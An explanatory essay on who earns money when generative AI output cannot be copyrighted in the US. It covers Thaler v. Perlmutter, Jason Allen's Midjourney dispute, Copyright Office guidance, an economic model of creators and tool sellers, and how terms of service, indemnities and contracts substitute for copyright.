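# Where economic value flows when AI outputs cannot be owned

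## What the law leaves unowned and who takes part in the market

Copyright is the legal power to stop others from copying and selling a text, picture, song or computer program. In the United States it covers only work that a human authored. Generative AI systems, which create text, images, music or code on request, produce a great deal of material with too little human authorship to qualify. Nobody holds a copyright in this uncopyrightable output, so anyone may copy it. Firms still buy and sell it for packaging, advertising, games and software. The people who make the work, the platforms that distribute it, the owners of the AI models and the owners of the computers that run them can all earn from those sales. Copyright law affects how they divide the money, but AI also affects it by making pictures and text cheap, as it would even if the law protected every output.

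Suppose a coffee roaster pays a designer $400 for an illustration of a heron to print on its bags. The designer types a dozen prompts into an image model, picks the best result and sends it over. A month later, a rival copies the heron from the first roaster's website and prints it on its own bags.

If the designer had drawn the heron by hand and sold the copyright along with it, the roaster could demand that the rival stop, and could sue for damages if it did not. The roaster has no copyright claim over the generated heron, so the $400 did not buy the exclusive right to use it. The roaster can keep printing its bags, since the rival has no copyright either. It can sue over the hand-drawn lettering if the rival copied that too, or over confusion if shoppers recognise the heron as the roaster's brand. It may also have a claim against the designer, if the contract promised exclusive rights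 that the designer never had.

Jason Allen used the AI image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the image. According to the design magazine BluPrint, Allen complained that this left him "no recourse against others who are blatantly and repeatedly stealing" it.

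### Thaler v. Perlmutter

In the leading US case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", an image generated by an AI system he had built and called the Creativity Machine. His application listed the machine as sole author and Thaler as owner, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's case summary, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Copyright Office refused. A federal district court in Washington upheld the refusal in August 2023, and the appeals court above it, the D.C. Circuit, did the same on 18 March 2025.

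The appeal judges based their decision on the wording of the Copyright Act of 1976. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in Allen's case, covers the relevant provisions. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, the author's widow, widower, children or grandchildren may exercise certain rights after the author's death, and the application form asks for the author's nationality. A machine has no lifespan, heirs or nationality, so the judges concluded that an author must be a person.

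The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) is narrower than it may look. The judges did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. Nor did they consider Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had given up that argument during the Copyright Office proceedings. The case therefore settles only what happens when nobody claims human authorship. In most commercial work, somebody prompts, chooses and edits, and wants to count as the author.

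Thaler asked the Supreme Court to take the case in October 2025, and groups with opposite aims urged it to agree (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*). A group of university professors wanted the rule overturned, partly because they thought it could hurt independent creators who work with AI tools. Two conservative advocacy organisations wanted the Court to confirm it, arguing that a mass of copyrighted AI works would expose other creators to heavy damages. Both positions rested partly on economic predictions. The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, advised against hearing the case and called the supposed threat to AI investment overstated. The Court declined the case without comment on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).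 That leaves the appeal ruling in place but does not endorse it, and the justices remain free to take up the question in a later case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*).

### Prompts, edits and arrangement

The main guidance on work that a person and a machine made together is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published that January after a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments. About half of the comments dealt with copyrightability, and the vast majority of those accepted that material generated wholly by AI gets no copyright. Commenters disagreed about works made partly by people and partly by AI. The Office decided to assess each human contribution separately, case by case.

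| What the person did | What copyright covers |
|---|---|
| Wrote prompts and accepted a result | Nothing in the generated result |
| Fed in a drawing of their own | The parts of that drawing still visible in the output |
| Made creative changes to a generated image | The changes |
| Selected and arranged generated images alongside their own text | The text and the arrangement, but no single generated image |
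| Used AI as an aid, for instance to clean up their own photograph | The photograph |

The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the technology then generally available, so it could change its mind about tools that give users finer control. It relies on the old rule that copyright covers expression, meaning the particular words or lines, but not ideas. In its brief in the Allen case, the Office compares the prompter to a client. Courts have held that a woman who described to programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the code, and that a builder who gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan was not an author of the finished drawings. But a man who directed a printer in specific detail on how to combine a set of maps could be the author, because the printer only carried out his instructions.

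A human illustrator who takes a commission owns a copyright and can sell it to the client, but when an AI model makes the illustration, the client has no one to buy a copyright from.

Allen's case tests how far the comparison holds. He entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four candidate images, and he used its "variations" feature to get four more in the style of one he liked. He then retouched his chosen image in Photoshop and enlarged it. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reports that he claims to have spent more than 100 hours on this and argues that prompting, selecting and directing are themselves authorship. The Office replies that Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions, and that its training data and the random noise it starts each picture from determine most of what appears.

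Allen's 624 attempts help both sides, because they show a great deal of work but also suggest that no single prompt fixed what the picture would look like. The Supreme Court held in 1991, in a dispute over a telephone directory, that work alone does not earn US copyright. Allen's better argument is that he chose the image from many. A photographer who takes 600 frames and keeps one owns the copyright in it. But the photographer also chose where to stand and when to press the shutter for that frame, while Allen saw each composition only after the software had produced it.

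Allen could probably have had a narrower copyright. The examiner found that his retouching added new creative authorship and offered to consider registering that part if he disclaimed the rest. He declined, and in September 2024 he sued. He asked the Colorado district court for judgment without a trial in August 2025, and the Office made the same request in January 2026. McBrayer, a law firm, expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 7 July.

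A work containing AI material can therefore be partly owned. In 2023 the Office limited its registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with Midjourney pictures, to the author's text and her selection and arrangement of words and images. Anyone may reuse a single picture from the comic, but copying the whole comic would infringe her copyright. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025, and by January 2026 it referred to thousands of registrations for works made with AI.

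Outsiders also struggle to tell how much a person contributed. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Office found out only because the prize had made national news. A rival cannot tell whether a person drew the heron on a coffee bag, retouched it or only prompted an AI for it, so a cautious firm may avoid copying it. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, published after the appeal ruling, predicted that the human-authorship requirement would have little practical effect. That seems right for work that people edit heavily before selling it, but less convincing for pictures generated by the thousand, where retouching a picture could easily cost more than the picture earns.

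Copyright is only one way to exclude competitors. Patents protect inventions, but US patent law also requires a human inventor, and Thaler lost a parallel case in 2022 over inventions he credited to another of his AI systems. A trade secret needs no author, so generated code that a firm keeps on its own servers can qualify, but the protection ends once the secret is out. A contract can forbid copying, but it binds only the people who agreed to it, and the rival roaster agreed to nothing. For the same reason, a model owner's terms of service cannot create a copyright that the law doesn't grant, even if they assign the output to the user. The Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that Thaler's ownership of the machine gave him the physical copies of its picture but no copyright in it. Other countries have different rules, and Thaler's lawyers cited Britain and China as friendlier to AI-made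 work.

### Who pays whom

The heron reaches the coffee bag through a chain of businesses, and payments run from the final buyer back up the chain. The roaster is the final buyer and pays the designer $400 for the picture. The designer is the creator, a person or firm that makes work for sale with or without AI. The designer pays perhaps $30 a month to the model owner, the company that trained the image model and sells access to it. The model owner pays a compute holder, a company that owns or supplies the chips, memory and data centres, for the computing used to train the model and to generate each picture users request.

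Many sales also go through a platform. If the roaster had found the heron in a stock library, an online catalogue of pictures to license, the library would have collected the fee, kept a share and passed the rest to the creator. Streaming services do the same for music. The market also includes rights holders, who own copyright in human-made work. Some of them sell model owners permission to train on that work, and others are in court over training without permission.

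Some of these payments are fixed and others are a percentage of the price. The designer pays the same $30 whether the heron is used to sell coffee for ten years or a rival copies it next week, so copying does not directly reduce the model owner's revenue. A platform that takes a percentage earns less as soon as copying lowers the price. Some companies operate at several points in the chain, such as Google, which designs chips, trains models and runs YouTube. The designer drops out of the chain if the roaster takes out a subscription and writes the prompts itself.

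An exclusive right is a legal power to stop others from copying or selling something. Only one publisher may sell a new thriller, but any publisher may print *Pride and Prejudice*, so there are many cheap editions of it. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. For a loaf of bread, it includes the flour, the power and a few minutes' labour, but not the price of the oven. Competition between sellers of identical goods tends to push the price down towards marginal cost, which is almost nothing for a copy of a digital picture.

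Economic rent is earnings above what a supplier needs to stay in business, usually because it holds something scarce. The only café past airport security can charge $6 for a coffee that costs $4 in town, but the airport owns the space and may take the extra $2 by raising the lease. A complementary asset is something a seller needs, besides the product, to make money from it. Anyone can copy a food truck's dumpling recipe, but only one truck has the permit for the spot outside the stadium. Market concentration is the share of sales that goes to the few largest firms. It is high in a town where two supermarkets sell nearly all the groceries, and low where forty market stalls compete.

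Uncopyrightable output raises a problem similar to the airport café's. Copyright makes a picture scarce by law, so the creator who holds it can charge for that scarcity. Without copyright, the roaster has less reason to pay $400. Suppose it now pays $150. The other $250 may go to the model owner or compute holder, if either has something scarce enough to charge more for, as the airport does. It may instead stay with buyers, either because the roaster keeps the saving or because competition passes it on to coffee drinkers. Some of the value may also be lost if the roaster decides that a picture it cannot keep to itself is not worth commissioning, and a heron picture that would have been worth more than it cost to make is never made.

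Finding out which of these happens requires comparing what the same designer, using the same model at the same price, would earn with a copyright in the heron and without one. Comparing illustration fees before and after image models arrived reveals little about the effect of copyright, because the models cut the cost of a picture in the same years.

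## What losing exclusive rights does to prices and earnings

When anyone may copy a picture, sellers who did not make it have an advantage over the person who did. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025) explains that a creator has to pay to make the work, while copiers do not, and new copiers can enter the market at any time. Suppose the designer draws the roaster's heron by hand and, with no copyright in it, offers it to a second coffee company for $400. A copier can offer the same file for $50, and another for $5. If this happens quickly, the designer never earns back the two days spent drawing, and a designer who expects this won't draw the heron.

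Copyright prevents this, but people who would have used the picture for $5 go without it at $400. That trade-off makes sense when the first copy is expensive to make, but AI makes it cheap. In their chapter on AI-made works in the volume Lutes edited, the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel argue that if the cost is low enough, creators need no exclusive right to cover it, and protecting the output would only restrict its use. They describe the question as largely unstudied. The U.S. Copyright Office published the volume, which grew out of a roundtable of economists, but takes no position on their ideas.

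It is not obvious whether model owners earn more or less when creators lose their copyright, and there are respectable arguments for both.

### The claim that value moves up the chain

An essayist in ArtsJournal argued that the value of work nobody can own "moves somewhere" rather than disappearing. The essay appeared in March 2026, on the day the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case. It imagines an illustrator who pays a monthly subscription to Midjourney or Adobe and generates pictures that her clients use to make money. Since she has no copyright, she cannot license the pictures or build a catalogue of them. The essayist concludes that "the artist keeps nothing", while the model owner keeps the subscription fee and the client keeps the picture.

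She keeps her fee for the job, though it may be smaller. The model owner's income in this story stays the same because her subscription is a fixed fee. If anyone gains, it is the buyer, her client, who pays her less. The essayist also argues that AI has made competent pictures so easy to create that a right to stop people copying them protects something no longer scarce. That argument would apply equally if every generated picture had a copyright.

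The Berkeley economist David Teece worked out a more careful version of the argument decades earlier. Teece (1986) asked why firms that invent something often earn little from it while customers and imitators do well, and found that when imitation is easy, the profit may go to the owners of complementary assets. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, uses the CAT scanner as an example. The British company EMI developed the scanner, for which its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield later shared a Nobel Prize, and began selling it in the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment. Rivals could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features, and EMI's patents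 gave it limited protection. EMI lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. The failure of the scanner business drove the company into a takeover in 1979, the year Hounsfield received the prize.

Teece's argument needs two conditions. First, the product has to be easy to copy, which he calls loose appropriability. His example is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method anyone can use once it is published, unlike the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. An uncopyrightable picture on a coffee bag is about as easy to copy as the algorithm. Second, the complementary asset has to be hard to obtain elsewhere. Running shoes are made mostly with general-purpose equipment, so a designer can choose among many factories and none can demand much. Mazda's rotary engine, by contrast, needed specialised repair shops. Teece thought that if a product were easy to copy and one firm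 had a complete monopoly over a specialised asset, all the profit could conceivably go to that firm, though he expected such cases to be rare.

An image model is hard to fit into this account. A hospital that bought an imitation scanner still needed someone to service it. A rival roaster that copies the heron needs bags, a printer and supermarket shelf space, but it doesn't need Midjourney. On Teece's reasoning, the profit from a freely copied picture should go to whoever controls something the copiers also need, such as the supermarket with the shelf space or a coffee brand that shoppers already trust. The model owner would gain only if people had to come back to the model instead of copying.

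*Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* (Teece, 2018) lists AI among the "enabling technologies", which keep improving and help many other firms to invent things, and argues that their pioneers usually capture a tiny share of the value. The glassmaker Pilkington, for example, invented the float process, which by 1974 had cut the cost of making glass by about 75 per cent, and licensed it for 6 per cent of revenue. Pilkington could not build glassworks all over the world, so it had to let others do it and keep most of the benefit. Teece wrote before there were chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, and model owners now sell subscriptions directly to designers and roasters, which puts them in a stronger position than Pilkington. But like Pilkington, they sell to customers in many industries and can't threaten to take over every one of them.

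### Derived demand

Model owners could also lose money when their customers lose copyright. In his 1890 textbook *Principles of Economics*, Marshall pointed out that people want bread for its own sake but want flour mills and ovens only to make bread. Economists call this derived demand. If bakers get less for each loaf, they will pay less for ovens.

An illustrator who sells one generated picture every six months at $400 earns about $67 a month from it, which covers a $30 subscription. At $150 a picture, the illustrator earns $25 a month and cancels. A busy designer keeps the subscription at either picture price. So the model owner loses the customers for whom the tool was only just worth having, and would have to cut the subscription price for everyone to get them back.

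The servicing that General Electric offered went with a finished product, as butter goes with bread. If people could copy loaves for free, few bakers would buy ovens, but people would still buy butter, and probably more of it. An image model is like an oven to the designer, who sells pictures for a living and would have less reason to buy the model if anyone could copy the pictures. A roaster that generates pictures for its own use doesn't need to sell them, so it would still have a reason to use the model, and may even use it more if designers go out of business. Whether the model owner gains or loses therefore depends heavily on how many of its customers sell what they make.

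### Yang and Zhang's model

*Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang 2024, revised December 2025) builds derived demand into a formal model with two periods. In the first, a regulator decides how strongly the law protects AI-made work and how much AI companies must pay for the works they train on. Creators then decide how to work. In the second, the AI company buys or collects training data, improves its tool and sets a new price, and creators decide again how to work.

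A work in the model is either good, and worth 1 to consumers, or worthless. A creator with full copyright collects a share β of the value of a good work, and consumers keep the rest. Creators differ in skill, x, which runs from 0 to 1. Each can do nothing and earn nothing, work by hand, or use the AI tool. The expected payoffs from the last two are:

uH = βx − cH

uA = φβ[λX + (1 − λ)x] − cA − p

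In the first line, x is the chance that a handmade work turns out well, and cH is the cost of making it. In the second line, the chance of a good result is a mixture of the model's quality, X, and the creator's skill, with the weight λ measuring how much of the job the model does. The creator spends less time on an AI-made work, so cA is smaller than cH, but also pays p for the tool. AI-copyrightability, φ, scales down what the creator can collect. At φ = 1 the law treats AI-made work like human work. Yang and Zhang keep φ above zero because a creator with no copyright can still earn something, such as by selling directly to a publisher.

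An extra unit of skill adds β to the payoff from working by hand, but only φβ(1 − λ) to the payoff from using AI, since the model does part of the work and the law protects less of the result. Very skilled creators therefore work by hand, creators with middling skill use the tool, and the least skilled may produce nothing. Setting uA equal to zero gives the skill at which using the tool starts to pay:

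lower threshold = (cA + p − λφβX) / [(1 − λ)φβ]

Setting uA equal to uH gives the skill at which creators go back to working by hand:

upper threshold = (λφβX + cH − cA − p) / {[1 − (1 − λ)φ]β}

If the lower threshold is below 0, even the least skilled creators use the tool, and if the upper threshold is above 1, nobody works by hand. If the tool is not good enough to attract anyone, creators with skill above cH/β work by hand and the rest create nothing.

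Weaker protection raises the lower skill threshold for using the tool and reduces the upper one. Some unskilled creators give up, and some skilled ones work by hand instead. A higher price for the tool has the same effect.

The effects on everyone else depend on how much training material is left. Yang and Zhang give video generation as an example of a market where plenty of existing material remains unused. In such a market, stronger protection for AI output always raises creators' income and the amount of AI-made work. Consumers may lose, because creators keep more of the value and some skilled people switch from better handmade work to cheaper AI work. But consumers may also gain from the additional works and, if the AI company has to pay for data, from a better model, because higher demand for the tool funds more training. If the model is good enough to start with, full protection for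 AI output combined with free use of existing works for training is best for both creators' income and total welfare.

Yang and Zhang give text as an example of scarce training data, because earlier models have used up most of what people have written. The AI company then depends on new human work to improve its model. Stronger protection for AI output draws creators away from human work, and if the company pays nothing for training material, the next model is worse than it would have been. If the company has to pay, stronger protection also raises demand for the tool, so the company buys more data and some creators find it worthwhile to supply it by working by hand. In Yang and Zhang's numerical examples, model quality first rises as protection gets stronger and then falls. A regulator who cares only about consumers picks the weakest protection, while one who cares about total welfare or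 better AI picks much stronger protection.

The scarcity result assumes that only human work improves a model. Yang and Zhang expect the result to hold as long as human work is more useful than AI output for improving a model. But they leave out the feedback that AI companies collect from users. Stronger protection brings more users and so more feedback, which could weaken the result.

Yang and Zhang's model cannot show whether value moves up the chain to the owner of the AI model. They assume that competition makes each AI company offer creators the best combination of price and quality it can without making a loss, so the company's profit is zero at every level of φ. Derived demand therefore affects the tool's quality and price but never the company's profit. They also leave out people who use an AI tool to make things for themselves, though they say a richer model would include them. In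 the model, a good work sells for the same amount however many others are on the market, so an increase in cheap pictures doesn't lower any illustrator's price.

### What a single seller would lose

Yang and Zhang's formulas also show what happens if one company sells the tool and keeps the profit. The example below is not theirs, but it uses the values from their illustrations (β = 0.6, cH = 0.3, cA = 0.05 and λ = 0.6). Model quality, X, stays at 0.5, and the seller has no running costs and charges the price that maximizes revenue. The total number of creators is set to 1, so revenue is the price multiplied by the share of creators who use the tool.

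With full protection, a creator with no skill can expect to collect 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 from an AI-made work, or 0.13 after the creator's own costs of 0.05. The seller's best price is also 0.13, because a higher price would drive away so many unskilled users that revenue would fall. At that price, everyone with skill below 0.83 uses the tool and the seller takes in 0.108.

If φ falls to 0.6, the unskilled creator collects 0.108 and has 0.058 left to spend on the tool. The seller's best price drops to 0.065. Even at that price, the least skilled 5 per cent drop out and everyone with skill above 0.64 works by hand. The price has halved, the seller has lost more than a quarter of its users, and its revenue is 0.039.

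| | One seller, φ = 1 | One seller, φ = 0.6 | Free tool, φ = 1 | Free tool, φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the tool | 0.130 | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of creators using it | 83% | 59% | 100% | 79% |
| Seller's revenue | 0.108 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |
| Creators' income after costs | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.250 | 0.141 |
| Consumers' gain | 0.217 | 0.284 | 0.200 | 0.306 |
| Total | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.450 | 0.447 |

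The seller loses 64 per cent of its revenue and the creators lose 25 per cent of their income. Creators with a skill of 0.9 lose nothing, since they work by hand in both cases. A creator with a skill of 0.7 earns 0.168 using the tool under full protection and 0.120 working by hand without protection. A creator with a skill of 0.3 keeps using the tool, and their income halves from 0.072 to 0.036. Consumers gain less than the seller and creators lose combined, because more creators now spend 0.3 working by hand when they could have spent 0.05 using the tool.

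The last two columns show the same change when competition has pushed the price of the tool down to its running cost, which is zero here. The creators now bear the whole loss. Their income falls by 0.109, and consumers gain 0.106 of that. A single seller loses income when copyright ends because it had been collecting much of what copyright was worth to the creators, while competing sellers collected none of it.

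In this example, a dominant model owner would want stronger copyright for its customers' output. Yang reached a similar conclusion in London Business School's *To copyright or not to copyright*, warning that where competition is limited, protecting AI output "may disproportionately benefit dominant tech firms", possibly at the expense of consumers.

The size of the loss depends on the numbers chosen, but the direction is fairly robust. With a much better model (X = 0.9), the seller's revenue still falls by 58 per cent, from 0.228 to 0.095. Nobody knows the real value of φ in the United States. Yang and Zhang cite a fall of about 32 per cent in freelance prices for AI art after a court ruling, which would put φ near 0.68 if nothing else affected prices.

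The example overstates the gain to buyers because it assumes that whatever the creator fails to collect on an AI-made work goes to consumers, and that the work is worth just as much to them as before. Those assumptions fit a song that someone listens to at home. But the roaster wanted a heron that no other coffee company could use, so it loses part of what it paid for when a rival prints the same bird.

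### When buyers generate their own pictures

Derived demand works against the model owner when its customers sell what they make, but the result can reverse when buyers use the tool themselves. Suppose a hundred cafés each want a menu picture and value it at $10. Generating one costs $3 with or without copyright, and the model owner receives that money. The model owner's revenue then depends on what kind of picture the cafés need and whether they can find copies.

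| Situation | Model owner's takings with copyright | Model owner's takings without copyright |
|---|---|---|
| One picture suits every café, and copies are easy to find | $3 | $3 |
| Each café needs a different picture | $300 | $300 |
| One picture would suit every café, but without copyright nobody supplies copies | $3 | $300 |

Suppose the cafés all want a picture of a croissant, and any nice croissant will do. With copyright, a creator pays $3 to generate one and licenses it to all hundred cafés. Without copyright, one café pays the $3 and the other 99 copy the picture from its website. The model owner sells one picture either way, and copyright only affects how the cafés and the creator divide the rest of the value.

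Even with copyright, the creator can charge each café only a little under $3, or almost $300 in all, because a café could generate its own croissant picture for $3. Before image models, the creator could have charged close to $10 a café for the same picture, or almost $1,000 in all. Cheap generation therefore lowers revenue by about $700 under any copyright law. Losing copyright removes the remaining $300 or so, which the cafés keep.

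The croissant picture would also be made without copyright, because a café that values it at $10 would spend $3 to generate it even if everybody else copied it. Reimers and Waldfogel had this possibility in mind when they asked whether cheap AI works need protection. If the picture cost $400 to make, no café would pay for it alone, even though a hundred cafés together value it at $1,000.

Now suppose each café wants a picture of its own front door. A copy of another café's picture is useless to it, so the cafés generate a hundred pictures, and the model owner earns $300 whether or not anyone can own them. Much commissioned work is specific to one buyer in this way. The roaster's heron is a partial exception, since a rival can use it too. If a rival does, the roaster may generate a different bird, which gives the model owner another sale.

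If the cafés all want a croissant picture again but nobody supplies copies, losing copyright raises the model owner's revenue. With copyright, a stock library generates one picture and licenses it to each café for a little under $3. Without copyright, another website could republish the library's whole catalogue, so the library closes. The cafés' own croissant pictures are on printed menus, where other cafés can't find them, so each café generates its own and the model owner collects $300 instead of $3. The cafés pay about what they paid before, but the library's profit of nearly $297 has gone to the model owner, as the *ArtsJournal* essayist's argument would suggest. Some of that money then goes to the compute holder, because the chips have to generate 99 more pictures than if the library had stayed open.

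For this to happen, generating a picture has to be easier than finding one to copy. That seems plausible when a prompt takes a minute and a search takes ten. But the extra sales are worth less as generation gets cheaper. At three cents a picture, the hundred cafés together would bring in $3. Many image tools also charge by the month, so a café that already subscribes pays nothing extra for its croissant picture. The model owner then gains only from cafés that subscribe because the library has closed.

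Copyright could also earn a model owner more than the $3 price suggests, if the owner could charge each customer according to what a picture will earn. A creator who can license one croissant picture to a hundred cafés at $10 each would pay up to $1,000 to generate it, provided the cafés had no cheaper way of getting one. Without copyright, no café would pay more than $10. Real model owners earn nowhere near $1,000, because they charge the same $30 a month to a designer who sells a picture once and to one who licenses it a hundred times. Teece gave the difficulty of charging customers different prices as one reason why owners of enabling technologies capture so little value. That difficulty also limits what model owners lose without copyright, since most of the income that the best-selling creators lose was never reaching the model owner.

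## Contracts, secrecy and other ways to keep others from copying

The 99 cafés that copied the croissant picture infringed no copyright, and they had never promised not to copy it. A seller can ask for such promises. It can also keep the work secret, sell it with something that is harder to copy, or add enough human work to earn a copyright. Most of these methods cost money to set up, so a coffee chain can use more of them than a freelance designer.

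### Terms of service

Anyone who uses an AI tool accepts the provider's standard contract, its terms of service. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals, the user owns the output "as between" the user and OpenAI, and OpenAI assigns the user all its rights in it, "if any". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the same "if any". This works like a quitclaim deed, in which someone signs over whatever claim they have to a house, which may be none. OpenAI has no copyright in a generated heron to sign over, but the designer does get its promise not to claim the heron.

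OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output, which the assignment does not cover. If a second designer types nearly the same prompt and gets nearly the same heron, neither designer has a claim against the other.

Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) give users ownership of their images "to the fullest extent possible under applicable law", but a company with more than $1 million a year in revenue owns its images only if it subscribes to the Pro or Mega plan. Midjourney has no copyright in a purely generated picture either, so it has no ownership to withhold from a large company on a cheaper plan. The rule binds the company because it agreed to the terms, and Midjourney can close its account. The rule lets Midjourney charge large customers more, though only roughly in line with the value they get, since a company's revenue is a poor guide to what any one picture earns.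 In the help page *Using Images & Videos Commercially*, Midjourney tells customers that they own everything they create, and also that it cannot offer guidance on copyright.

The plans differ more in what the provider may do with the output and in who pays if someone else sues over it. Anthropic's consumer terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to its *Trust & Compliance Center*.

| Service | Who gets the output | What the provider may do with it | Who covers infringement claims |
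|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for individuals | The user | Train on it, unless the user opts out | Business users cover OpenAI |
| OpenAI's API and ChatGPT Enterprise | The customer | Limited uses, such as running the service | OpenAI covers the customer, with exceptions |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | The user | Train on it, unless the user opts out | Users cover Anthropic |
| Claude's API and business services | The customer | No training | Anthropic covers paid use, with exceptions |
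| Midjourney | The user, but large firms only on Pro or Mega | Copy, adapt and sublicense it for ever | Users cover Midjourney |

All three companies forbid customers to build competing products with their services, including rival models. OpenAI also forbids users to pass off output as human-made, and Midjourney forbids them to mislead people about where an image came from. The last two rules limit users' ability to deter copying by claiming that a person drew the heron. OpenAI's rules still let users say nothing about how it was made, which leaves rivals unsure whether a person drew it.

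But a rival won't have to guess if the designer wants to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), a briefing that the service's lawyers updated on 17 November, explains that a copyright exists without registration, but its owner must register before suing for infringement. Applicants must identify the AI-generated parts and give up any claim to them. So unless the designer lies to the Copyright Office, a rival that ignores the designer's threats and is sued will learn how little the designer owns.

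### Indemnities

A generated picture can also infringe somebody else's copyright, for instance if it closely resembles a work in the training data. An AI company with enough money can offer buyers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover their losses from infringement claims. An indemnity doesn't stop others from copying the picture, but cautious buyers will pay for it, so the company can sell it in addition to the output.

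OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) indemnify API customers, who connect their own software to the models, and customers of the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions of ChatGPT. The output clause does not cover ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller teams. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover paid use by customers of any size, so a freelance writer who pays for API access to do their work gets the same indemnity as a bank.

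Individuals on consumer plans get no such promise, and Anthropic's consumer users have to indemnify Anthropic. Midjourney requires the same of its users on every plan, including those for large companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that Disney and Universal are suing Midjourney over images of characters from films including *Frozen*. If a studio instead sued the roaster over a picture, the roaster would have to defend itself.

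### Exclusivity clauses and people who never signed

A client can also ask for exclusive rights in its contract with whoever makes an image for it. *AI Copyright Is Three Problems and Your Contract Covers One* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an advertising agency whose client pays extra for such a clause. Six months later, a competitor copies the illustration and runs it under its own headline. If an AI model did most of the work, the clause binds only the agency, because "the competitor never signed anything".

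The clause still has some value, since it stops the designer from selling the picture twice. Suppose the roaster would lose $1,000 if a rival used the same heron, and it estimates a 10 per cent chance that the designer resells the picture and a 20 per cent chance that a stranger copies it. The designer's promise is then worth about $100 to the roaster, while a copyright that prevented both would be worth about $300. Even $100 may be too high unless the clause also covers similar pictures, because the designer can generate a slightly different heron in a minute and sell it to a competitor.

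Contract has protected a business built on uncopyrightable material before. In the early 1990s, ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling listings from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold the database on disc to the public for about $150 and charged businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and sold access to the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses. A federal appeals court assumed that the database had no copyright but enforced ProCD's licence, which limited the consumer version to non-commercial use.

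In *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, Judge Easterbrook (1996) explained that without the licence, people could buy the discs at the consumer price and resell the data to businesses, and ProCD would have to raise the price for everyone. Like ProCD's licence, Midjourney's revenue rule depends on customers keeping a promise.

Federal copyright law overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Easterbrook held that a contract is not equivalent, because it binds only the people who made it. According to Mondaq's *Non Copyright Liability for Web Copying*, he reasoned that someone who found the disc in the street could do as they liked with the data. ProCD could enforce its licence against Zeidenberg because he had bought the discs himself and the software showed him the licence each time it ran. The roaster's heron, however, appears on thousands of bags, and anyone can see it without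 agreeing to a contract.

Courts have since disagreed about how far to follow Easterbrook. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) discusses two companies that tried to use their terms of service to control material they did not own. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, sued Google for displaying its transcriptions. Genius had no copyright in the lyrics, so it relied on its terms. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim in 2022 because it amounted to a claim over copying. In 2024 a judge in California, William Alsup, rejected a similar claim by the social network X against Bright Data, which had collected and sold public posts. He accused X of trying to entrench "its own private copyright system".

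Alsup was concerned with terms that a company imposes on hundreds of millions of people, which he distinguished from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate. The roaster's agreement with the designer is closer to a negotiated contract. A notice on the roaster's website forbidding visitors to copy the heron is closer to imposed terms, and many visitors would never have agreed to it. In another 2024 case, Meta could not enforce its terms against Bright Data for collecting pages that anyone could see without logging in.

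### Whether AI developers need copyright in the output

IP STARS, a directory of intellectual property lawyers, argues in an article that terms of service have been the main source of rights in AI output for the past three years, and that the value of AI to its developers does not depend on copyright. It notes that by 2025 people had generated about 15 billion images with AI and most newly published web articles were AI-written, even though the law in most places gave the output little protection.

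The argument is fairly convincing about how developers get paid. They can charge for access to a model on their own servers without owning its output, and a customer who wants another picture has to come back. Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies own anything their models deliver, and ask what the companies sell "beyond access to the compute".

But customers cannot use the developer's terms to stop a rival who copies the heron from a coffee bag. Developers face the same problem when they try to restrict output. As Henderson and Lemley explain, a user can post output online, and anyone who finds it can use it without accepting any terms. They reported in December 2024 that no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, and that developers had only suspended some accounts.

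Developers can do well without copyright in the output and still earn less than they would with it. The 15 billion images show that people will use these tools without copyright, but they might use them more if the output were protected. In the earlier example with a single seller of an AI tool, revenue fell by 64 per cent when its customers lost much of their protection, although the seller's own terms stayed the same.

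### Secrecy, servers and lead time

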